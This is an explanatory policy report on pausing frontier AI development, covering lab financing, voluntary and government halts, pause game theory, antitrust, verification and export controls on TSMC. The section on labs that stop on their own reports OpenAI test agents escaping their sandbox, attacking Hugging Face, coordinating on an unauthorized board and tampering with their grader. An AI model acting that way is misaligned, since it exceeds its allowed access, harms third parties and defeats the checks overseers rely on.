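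Lenders might react before the labs' revenue fell. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. Chakravarty reports in *Oracle climbs as AI-fueled backlog growth deflects spending worries* that much of Oracle's newly contracted business relies on customers to pay in advance or supply their own chips. On December 4, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

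Chipmakers have also tied themselves to the labs' success. TSMC, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron joined Google and Microsoft in a plan to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public.

A pause would therefore affect plans for new fabs more than the chips due in the next few months. If the labs' orders stopped growing for several years, TSMC might build less, as it did when it doubted future demand in 2023. A pause of a few months would give TSMC little reason to build less, especially if everyone expected training to resume.

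### Do labs' own chips make them independent?

OpenAI is preparing to use its own AI chips, and Anthropic is buying TPUs to run in data centers outside Google's cloud. Both want to depend less on Nvidia and the cloud companies. Anthropic told investors that it is moving from a cloud-only approach toward dedicated data centers and chips it leases directly. This would make it harder for a cloud company to cut Anthropic off, but the chips' owners could still repossess them if Anthropic defaulted on the lease.

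OpenAI and Anthropic both still depend on TSMC. OpenAI developed its chip with Broadcom, which has no leading-edge fabs, and TSMC reportedly manufactures it. Anthropic spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but TSMC makes the main processors for all four. Microsoft, which trains its own models as well as hosting OpenAI's, reports 40 percent better performance per watt when it runs them on its Maia 200 chip, which TSMC also makes.

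Custom chips also need HBM and advanced packaging. They would give a lab more bargaining power with Nvidia, but a production halt would stop both custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic's reported talks with Samsung could lead to a real alternative, but if the move took as long as Tesla's, volume production would not begin until about two years after a contract.

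## What happens when labs are asked or ordered to stop

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted part of its own training, and the US government made Anthropic take two models offline. In September, the heads of four frontier labs agreed that the industry should slow down. None of this stopped labs from developing more capable models. A lab that stops alone risks falling behind competitors, and American competition law makes it risky for labs to agree on a common pace. A government order to pause would avoid both problems, but the power the US government used against Anthropic concerns access to finished models.

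### Labs that stop on their own

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. The company had also committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, but removed that commitment in February 2026. A lab can always rewrite its own rules, and it has the most reason to do so when competitors are close behind.

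OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer after losing control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In July it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. They broke into Hugging Face to meet a goal of the test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

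On August 18, OpenAI announced what it had halted in response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) describe several separate halts. Two involved reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Work that OpenAI halted | State on August 18 |
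|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, under tighter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold while smaller runs test the safeguards |
| Research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet | Resuming one by one after review |
| Work on Astra, its next major model | Largely suspended until its computing environments meet new security standards |

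OpenAI's own rules required part of this. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might reach its Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level before development can continue.

OpenAI reported that the measures caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

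So a lab can stop quickly, even in a close race. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, it told the public only afterwards, and no competitor had to stop as well.

In September, OpenAI also shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but a lab can still use an unreleased model for its own research and to build the next one. That month, Elon Musk of xAI said research was unlikely to slow down, but companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India.

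### Why a lab hesitates to stop alone

The campaign Stop the AI Race wants each lab to promise that it will pause if the other major labs do, which is a much easier promise to make than one to stop alone. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if everyone else joined it.

An example with two labs shows why. Each lab decides whether to pause and scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). It gives a 4 to continuing while its competitor pauses, because it would gain customers and a technical lead. It gives a 3 to both pausing, which reduces the danger without putting either lab behind, a 2 to both continuing, and a 1 to pausing alone.

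| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Suppose A promises to pause exactly as long as B does. B can no longer get 4 by continuing while A pauses, because A would resume as soon as B continued. B has to choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a race worth 2, so it pauses. A risks almost nothing by promising this, because if B refuses, A continues and gets the 2 it would have had anyway.

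This works only if A can tell whether B has really paused. Let p be the probability that A discovers secret training. If A discovers it, A resumes and B gets 2. Otherwise B gets 4. On average, cheating gives B:

2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

An honest pause is worth 3 to B, so B does better by cheating whenever p, the chance that A discovers the cheating, is below one half. If B values a secret lead at 6 instead of 4, it does better by cheating unless p is at least three quarters. Slow discovery makes cheating more attractive, because B keeps whatever lead it has gained by then.

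The rankings are assumptions, and labs may not share them. A lab that expects a dangerous model to harm its maker too might prefer a joint pause even to being ahead. It would then have no reason to cheat and would need only assurance that the others had stopped. A lab that thinks the danger is small might prefer a race to a joint pause, and a competitor's promise to stop would not change its mind.

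There are also more than two major labs, and if each makes its pause depend on all the others, a single refusal means that none has to pause. A promise that covers only American labs would be easier to bring into force, but Chinese labs are only months behind and could keep going.

### What would count as a pause?

Labs that make such promises need to agree on what pausing means. Reports on OpenAI's two-week stop differ. AFP wrote that the company had halted training of its latest models, Reuters wrote that it had paused model testing, and Help Net Security described a pause in reinforcement learning. Smaller training runs continued while the largest one was on hold. A competitor that had promised to stop whenever OpenAI did would not have known whether to stop.

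Holland & Knight, an American law firm, says labs could agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the way they structure training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. A limit on computing power is the easiest to state, but it doesn't cover what models gain when they reason for longer after training. A limit on AI-assisted research would address the labs' worries more directly, but it would be hard to define because their engineers use AI for much of their ordinary programming.

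Labs could instead agree on checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into computers on its own at a certain rate, its developer could not train it further or release it until it passed agreed safety tests. This would let harmless work continue, but it would depend entirely on the tests, and in July OpenAI's agents had tried to manipulate a test of this kind.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

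OpenAI's loss of control, and similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, led to calls for a joint slowdown. More than 1,000 tech employees signed a petition asking the US government to support one, according to AFP. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed that labs do not fully control their agents. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

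He proposes three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts lasting access to its systems, much like that of an employee. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
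3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In the essay, Amodei wants labs to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is safe. He says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

Amodei thinks an earlier pause would have achieved little. The models of 2023 had little ability to act independently or deceive people, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models do show such behavior, and he believes an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the risk.

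He also prefers regulation to voluntary agreement because a law would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Since laws take time, he wants labs to begin setting standards themselves.

### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and Altman said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. The endorsements committed them to little, because none of the three promised to slow training by a specific amount or by a specific date.

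President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed one. Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei had given China some grounds for suspicion, because he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the country, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

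Some American critics see the proposal as a way for large labs to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused the labs of trying to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while a startup cannot. It notes that Amodei did not propose making labs liable for the harm their products cause, which would cost them more as that harm grew. The criticism identifies a real advantage for Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the danger is real or the rule is needed.

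On September 29, the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new official name for AI. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company is to set up internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside audit and a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. These commitments resemble Amodei's first step, but they don't limit how fast labs may develop models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is also not legally enforceable. That may explain why people who disagreed about slowing down signed it.

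Demand for chips kept growing. Anthropic's spending commitments for computing power rose by more than 70 percent after September, and in October ASML still expected more orders than it could fill. This growth is consistent with the proposal, because labs that pace themselves would still train models and serve users, and would also need computing power for additional tests and monitoring.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. The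 company would make that judgment itself, as it would have under its earlier commitment to pause.

### Competition law

In the two-lab example, a joint pause makes both labs better off. Such mutual gains are why competition authorities distrust agreements between competitors, since companies that agree to produce less usually benefit at their customers' expense. The table cannot show whether the labs gain from greater safety or from weaker competition.

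The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For most joint projects, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat price fixing and agreements that serve only to restrict output as illegal without weighing the benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a pacing agreement in this second group, in which case the labs' concern for safety would probably not be a defense.

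The firm sees less risk if labs invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. But in the two-lab example, that would leave out the commitment that matters, a promise by each lab to slow down. Matching public promises to pause might also be risky, since a court could treat them as an agreement.

Labs have more freedom to exchange information about dangers. In 2014, American competition authorities said that companies could usually share technical details of cyberattacks without breaking the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this guidance a useful model for AI safety, but not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

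Amodei suggests government mediation or waivers from competition law. American officials are skeptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with concerns.

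A law that set the pace itself would largely avoid the problem, because labs would be following a rule instead of making a deal with each other. Embedded evaluators don't require an agreement between competitors, so Anthropic could go ahead with them alone.

### Why a training pause is hard to check

Satellite images and power use can reveal an idle fab, but a lab that stops training keeps its data centers running because it still has to serve users. The main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model would use less than 4 percent of the power Patel expects the company to have at the end of 2026, so an outsider watching the power supply could easily miss a run of that size.

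Even inside the data center, training can look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's answers, just as they do for customers. But in training, the lab then uses the results to change the model's weights. An inspector therefore has to know what the software is doing as well as how busy the chips are.

Labs can also restart quickly, because they save copies of a model during training and can continue from the latest one whenever chips are free. A fab that has stopped completely needs about five months to turn new wafers into finished accelerators, which gives others time to notice and respond. OpenAI had already resumed some of its training when it announced the two-week stop, and it did not tell Reuters when the stop had begun.

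Embedded evaluators could see much more than a satellite can. With access like an employee's, they could compare a lab's records of its computing jobs with what it had promised, and ask staff about work that looked suspicious. They would still need a complete list of the data centers the lab uses, since it could rent chips elsewhere.

The evaluators may also lack independence. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to the state, which can punish a bank. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, so Accenture could lose a large contract if it displeased Anthropic. Amodei first suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies. Sacks disputes METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's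 investors and staff. Another lab deciding whether to stay paused would have to trust these evaluators, so it may want a say in choosing them.

### What the US government did in June 2026

Governments can act against a lab that does not want to stop. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

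The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that labs could release almost no new models if the government judged every model this strictly. It still thought the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

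Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later defended the letter before lawmakers. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. It has regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. For the Anthropic letter, it cited two powers:

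- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations allow license requirements where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

It is doubtful whether these powers cover access to a model. A user abroad receives the model's answers but not its weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The second power also concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

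The government could reply that access to a model can give away the technology itself, because a competitor can train its own model on a large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

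Three days later, Commerce allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The second letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told employees the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick had also called Altman to warn him against going ahead before more agencies agreed. OpenAI had good reason to comply after what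 had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

Officially, government review of new models was voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, invites labs to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners receive them. It states that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The letter to Anthropic did not formally contradict the order, because Commerce relied on export law. In practice, a lab that declined the voluntary review now knew that the government might restrict its model anyway.

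Neither the letter nor the request called for a lab to stop training. The letter could still have slowed development, because it kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models for two weeks. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading could require licenses for foreign staff who build or maintain AI systems. A government could therefore use export controls to disrupt a lab's research, but it would probably need a new law to order a training pause openly.

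### The lawsuit to block frontier development

In November 2026, opponents of the labs filed a lawsuit asking a court to block further development of frontier models, which the government had not done. If they won, the order would bind labs that would never pause voluntarily, and the labs would not have to reach an agreement with each other first.

A court would move more slowly than the Commerce Department, whose letter took effect the same evening. The court would normally hear both sides first, and the labs could appeal. A judge would also have to define frontier development precisely enough for a lab to know which work to stop, and find a way to check that the lab had complied. Chinese labs could continue unless their own government stopped them.

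## How a foundry can be made to stop producing AI chips

Governments have more experience stopping foundries than labs. Since 2020, the United States has made TSMC cut off customers three times, with orders aimed mainly at China, although most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. No government has ordered a foundry to stop making AI chips for everyone, and existing law may not allow such an order.

### Who could give the order

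Taiwan has the most direct authority over TSMC, because the company's headquarters and most of its advanced fabs are there. So far it has made little use of that authority against AI chips. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that in October 2026 shipping AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, planned to make it a crime by adding advanced chips and AI servers to the list of controlled goods, but he gave no date.

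Taiwan exports nearly all the AI accelerators it makes, so banning their export to every country would have almost the same effect as banning production. A ban on exports to China alone would leave most of TSMC's AI business unaffected. Taiwan's president could also issue an emergency decree, which must go to the legislature within ten days and lapses if the legislature rejects it. The constitution allows such decrees only for imminent dangers and serious economic crises, so the government would have to argue that AI chips create such a danger or crisis. The government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, far too little to direct the company as a shareholder.

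TSMC could decide on its own to stop making AI chips. It has dropped individual customers without being ordered to, but refusing all AI chips would cost it most of its revenue. During the shortage, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, promised that the company would not "play favorites among our customers", according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

In public, TSMC's leaders have discussed AI mainly in terms of demand. Wei said in January 2026 that he had spent months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real, and that their evidence satisfied him. He does not appear to have said what TSMC would do if someone asked it to stop making AI chips altogether. When new American rules took effect in November, the company said only that it would comply. TSMC would therefore probably not stop until it was ordered to.

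### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the authority to require an export license for a product made with American technology, software or equipment, even if the product is made abroad and never enters the country. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if the factory used a machine designed in the United States.

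Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company orders an AI accelerator from TSMC's fabs in Tainan. Four questions decide whether TSMC may deliver it:

1. **Did American technology produce the chip?** The law asks whether the chip is the "direct product" of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* sets out this test. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the answer is yes. It would be the same at any other leading-edge fab.
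2. **Does the United States control this kind of chip?** Since October 2022 it has controlled chips above certain performance limits, which include the main AI accelerators.
3. **Is the customer covered?** Since November 2023 the rule has applied wherever the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The Singapore address therefore makes no difference.
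4. **Will the Commerce Department grant a license?** For shipments to China, officials start from the presumption that they will refuse.

If TSMC delivered the chip anyway, the United States could fine it. TSMC could reportedly face a penalty of $1 billion or more over an earlier case, described below. The US government could also withhold machines and spare parts. TSMC already needs a yearly American license to bring controlled equipment into its fab in Nanjing, China, according to Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'* (2026). That fab brings in only about 2.4 percent of TSMC's revenue, but the company's fabs in Taiwan also depend on American suppliers.

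The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can use these powers quickly because it can change its rules without first asking for public comment. It can act even faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which binds one company without any published rule. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026.

### Would the same powers stop chips for American customers?

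Most of the world's AI chips go to American companies, and the legal basis for stopping those chips is much weaker. Export law governs goods that leave the United States or move between foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a chip that TSMC makes in Arizona and a cloud company installs in Texas. For now, Arizona-made processors that need advanced packaging must first go to Asia. The Commerce Department could try to block that shipment, but only until American plants can do the packaging.

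The Commerce Department also keeps a list of approved chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A foundry can rely on what these companies say about a chip when deciding whether the chip needs a license. Officials might try to stop Nvidia's production in Taiwan by removing the company from the list, but that is not what the list is for. Congress wrote the underlying law to keep technology from foreign militaries and other threats to national security, so the government would have to persuade a court that chips in American data centers are such a threat. Its letter to Anthropic shows that it is willing to interpret these powers broadly, and that a company may comply long before a court rules.

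US policy has so far protected American customers' supply of chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain AI chips to go to China only if making them takes no foundry capacity away from customers in the United States. It also limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume that American customers receive. Stopping production for American customers too would probably require a new US law or an order from Taiwan's government.

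### Huawei in 2020

On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made from Huawei's designs. Huawei had brought in about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that day. The rule allowed TSMC to finish wafers already in production if it shipped them within 120 days, and the last shipments went out by mid-September. In August, Commerce extended the ban to standard chips that Huawei might buy from other designers.

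The order hurt Huawei far more than TSMC. Huawei lost its source of advanced phone processors and soon dropped out of the world's five largest phone makers. TSMC's revenue grew by about 31 percent in 2020, because other customers wanted the capacity.

Huawei reduced the impact by stockpiling chips before the deadline. It later moved some production to the Chinese foundry SMIC and also found a way to have chips made at TSMC again.

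### The order of November 2024

In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI server and found a die made by TSMC in one of its Ascend processors. TSMC had made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered it as its own product. TSMC reported the discovery to the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, according to GZERO Media's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*.

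John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024, in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. His figure is consistent with the roughly $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo ordered. If a 7-nanometer wafer cost about $10,000 and held 60 usable dies, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers containing three million usable dies.

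A few weeks after the discovery, Commerce sent TSMC an "is informed" letter. TSMC told Chinese customers it would suspend shipments of AI chips and GPUs made with 7-nanometer or newer processes from November 11, according to The Hindu's *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China* (2024). *Further Chip Restrictions on China* gives the date as November 13 and names Alibaba and Baidu among the customers. Either way, the order took effect within days. Shilov's *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI processors to China* notes that the letter did not cover chips for cars and consumer devices.

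Under the ban, TSMC could still accept a Chinese customer's order if it checked the design and the chip stayed below the American performance limits. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process in November 2026, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Reuters, which wrote the story, could not confirm how they had arranged this.

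TSMC obeyed quickly in both cases, but it lost little money by doing so because it could sell the capacity to someone else. A halt that covered all AI chips would give it a much stronger reason to delay or go to court. The Sophgo affair also shows that a foundry told to stop making AI chips has to recognize the chips themselves, because checking the name on an order is not enough.

### How a foundry recognizes an AI chip

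High-bandwidth memory is the clearest sign that a chip is meant for AI, since few other chips use it. Large dies and CoWoS packaging are weaker signs, because some server processors also have them and a designer can split a large die into several small ones. The most direct evidence is in the circuits, because AI accelerators devote much of their area to multiplying matrices. But contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

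A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would have inspectors monitor fabs. Its notes give a more optimistic view, describing current AI chips as easy to tell from phone chips by their memory and matrix circuits. That is true of today's leading accelerators, but a ban would give designers good reason to disguise their chips, as some already do to get round export controls.

BIS dealt with disguised orders in its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, which relies on facts that a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry always knows which process it is using. It can also estimate the number of transistors without opening the design file:

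transistors ≈ area of the die × transistors per unit of area for that process

A 5-nanometer process fits roughly 140 million transistors on a square millimeter. At that density, a die reaches BIS's main threshold of 30 billion transistors at about 214 square millimeters, about a quarter of the size of an H100 die.

Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or newer process is a controlled AI chip. There were originally three ways to overcome this presumption:

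- An approved or "authorized" designer vouches for the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit for chips without HBM rises in later years to as much as 40 billion, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The count includes all the dies in the package. Under earlier guidance, a foundry had to treat a chip as suspicious only if it had both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company build it into a more powerful package.

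The table compares four well-known chips with the 30-billion-transistor threshold to show how well it separates AI accelerators from other chips. The transistor counts come from the chips' designers and can differ from a foundry's estimate.

| Chip | Transistors | HBM | Which side of the line | AI accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, a phone processor | 19 billion | No | Below | No |
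| AMD EPYC 9654, a large server processor | About 90 billion | No | Above | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | Yes | Above | Yes |
| Groq's first inference chip | About 27 billion | No | Below | Yes |

The line misclassifies two of the four chips. This matters little for the server processor under export rules, because AMD is an approved designer and can vouch for it. In a general halt, AMD's assurance would carry less weight, since AMD also sells AI accelerators and would want to get them through. TSMC could still point to the processor's lack of HBM, but it could not rely on packaging for long, because AMD's Venice server processor will also use advanced packaging.

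Groq's chip is the harder case. It performs up to 750 trillion eight-bit operations a second, more than a third of the H100's peak. American export rules score a chip by multiplying this number by the length of the operands in bits, and they control chips that score 4,800 or more. Groq's chip scores 750 × 8 = 6,000, so the rules cover it, although it would seem harmless from its transistor count. It would be a poor substitute for an H100 in training, because it holds only 230 megabytes of data and a large model needs hundreds of such chips. A halt might leave the chip out if the only aim were to slow the training of new models, but would have to include it if the aim were also to limit the use of AI.

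A foundry could identify such chips by measuring their speed. Customers test engineering samples before mass production, so a government could require them to hand over a few for inspectors to run.

### The due diligence rule since 2025

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate plan for controlling AI chip exports worldwide. The foundry rule relied on a license requirement from that plan, so it became unclear whether the foundry rule still applied in full. Moolenaar asked for clarification in August 2026 and wrote that foundries had generally followed the foundry rule in the meantime.

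On November 19, 2026, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. A foundry now needs a license to ship a controlled advanced chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Designers from China and several other countries can no longer avoid the license requirement by having a foundry or packager count their chips' transistors. The 30-billion-transistor threshold still applies to other designers.

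To count as authorized, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this requirement excludes Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them individually. Authorized status is temporary. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for full approval, after which an applicant keeps the status for 180 days.

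The Straits Times reports that TSMC reacted within a day or so by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a license. Affected customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC also began checks of a kind that might have exposed Sophgo, looking more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad.

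The stop affected many chips unrelated to AI. TSMC and Samsung suspended deliveries of some smartphone chips to Chinese customers while they applied for licenses, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. TSMC reportedly also held back shipments to some designers outside China. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* expected delays for chip developers worldwide, including makers of chips for self-driving cars. TSMC has not confirmed this wider pause, and its length is unknown.

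A foundry that risks heavy fines for a wrong delivery has good reason to halt shipments before checking which chips are banned. A general halt on AI chips could therefore disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars for some weeks, even if the order exempted them. Publishing clear technical criteria well before the order would reduce the disruption, but it would also give customers time to stock up, as Huawei did.

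### What happens on the production lines

The mildest step is to refuse new AI designs. TSMC would keep making the accelerators it already has masks for, so the number of chips would keep growing but the chips would stop improving. To stop that growth as well, TSMC would have to stop putting new AI wafers into production and decide what to do with about three months' worth of unfinished ones.

A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 30,000 in progress. If TSMC scrapped them, it would lose up to $600 million in sales, at $20,000 for each finished wafer. It could not leave them all where they are, because exposed surfaces can degrade between certain steps, but engineers can hold wafers at safer points in the process. In the Huawei case, the American government gave TSMC 120 days to finish the wafers in progress, a little longer than a wafer spends in the fab.

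TSMC could also finish the wafers and store the dies without packaging them. This would save the silicon and still keep accelerators off the market. But it would create a stockpile that packagers could turn into accelerators in about ten weeks, and a rival state might see the stockpile as preparation for breaking the halt.

The empty lines could make other chips. TSMC is used to such changes and already shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer generations. Finding enough orders would be harder. If AI takes 86 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expect, makers of phones and ordinary computers could hardly order enough other chips to replace that work, and some of the equipment would sit idle.

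Staff at an idle fab still have to keep the air clean and the machines under vacuum, and engineers have to run test wafers to check that the process still works. When a storm in February 2021 cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, Samsung lost around 71,000 wafers and needed about six weeks to get back to normal, even though its staff and machines were all still there. A planned stop should destroy less. After several years idle, though, many engineers would have left, and TSMC might have to raise its yields all over again.

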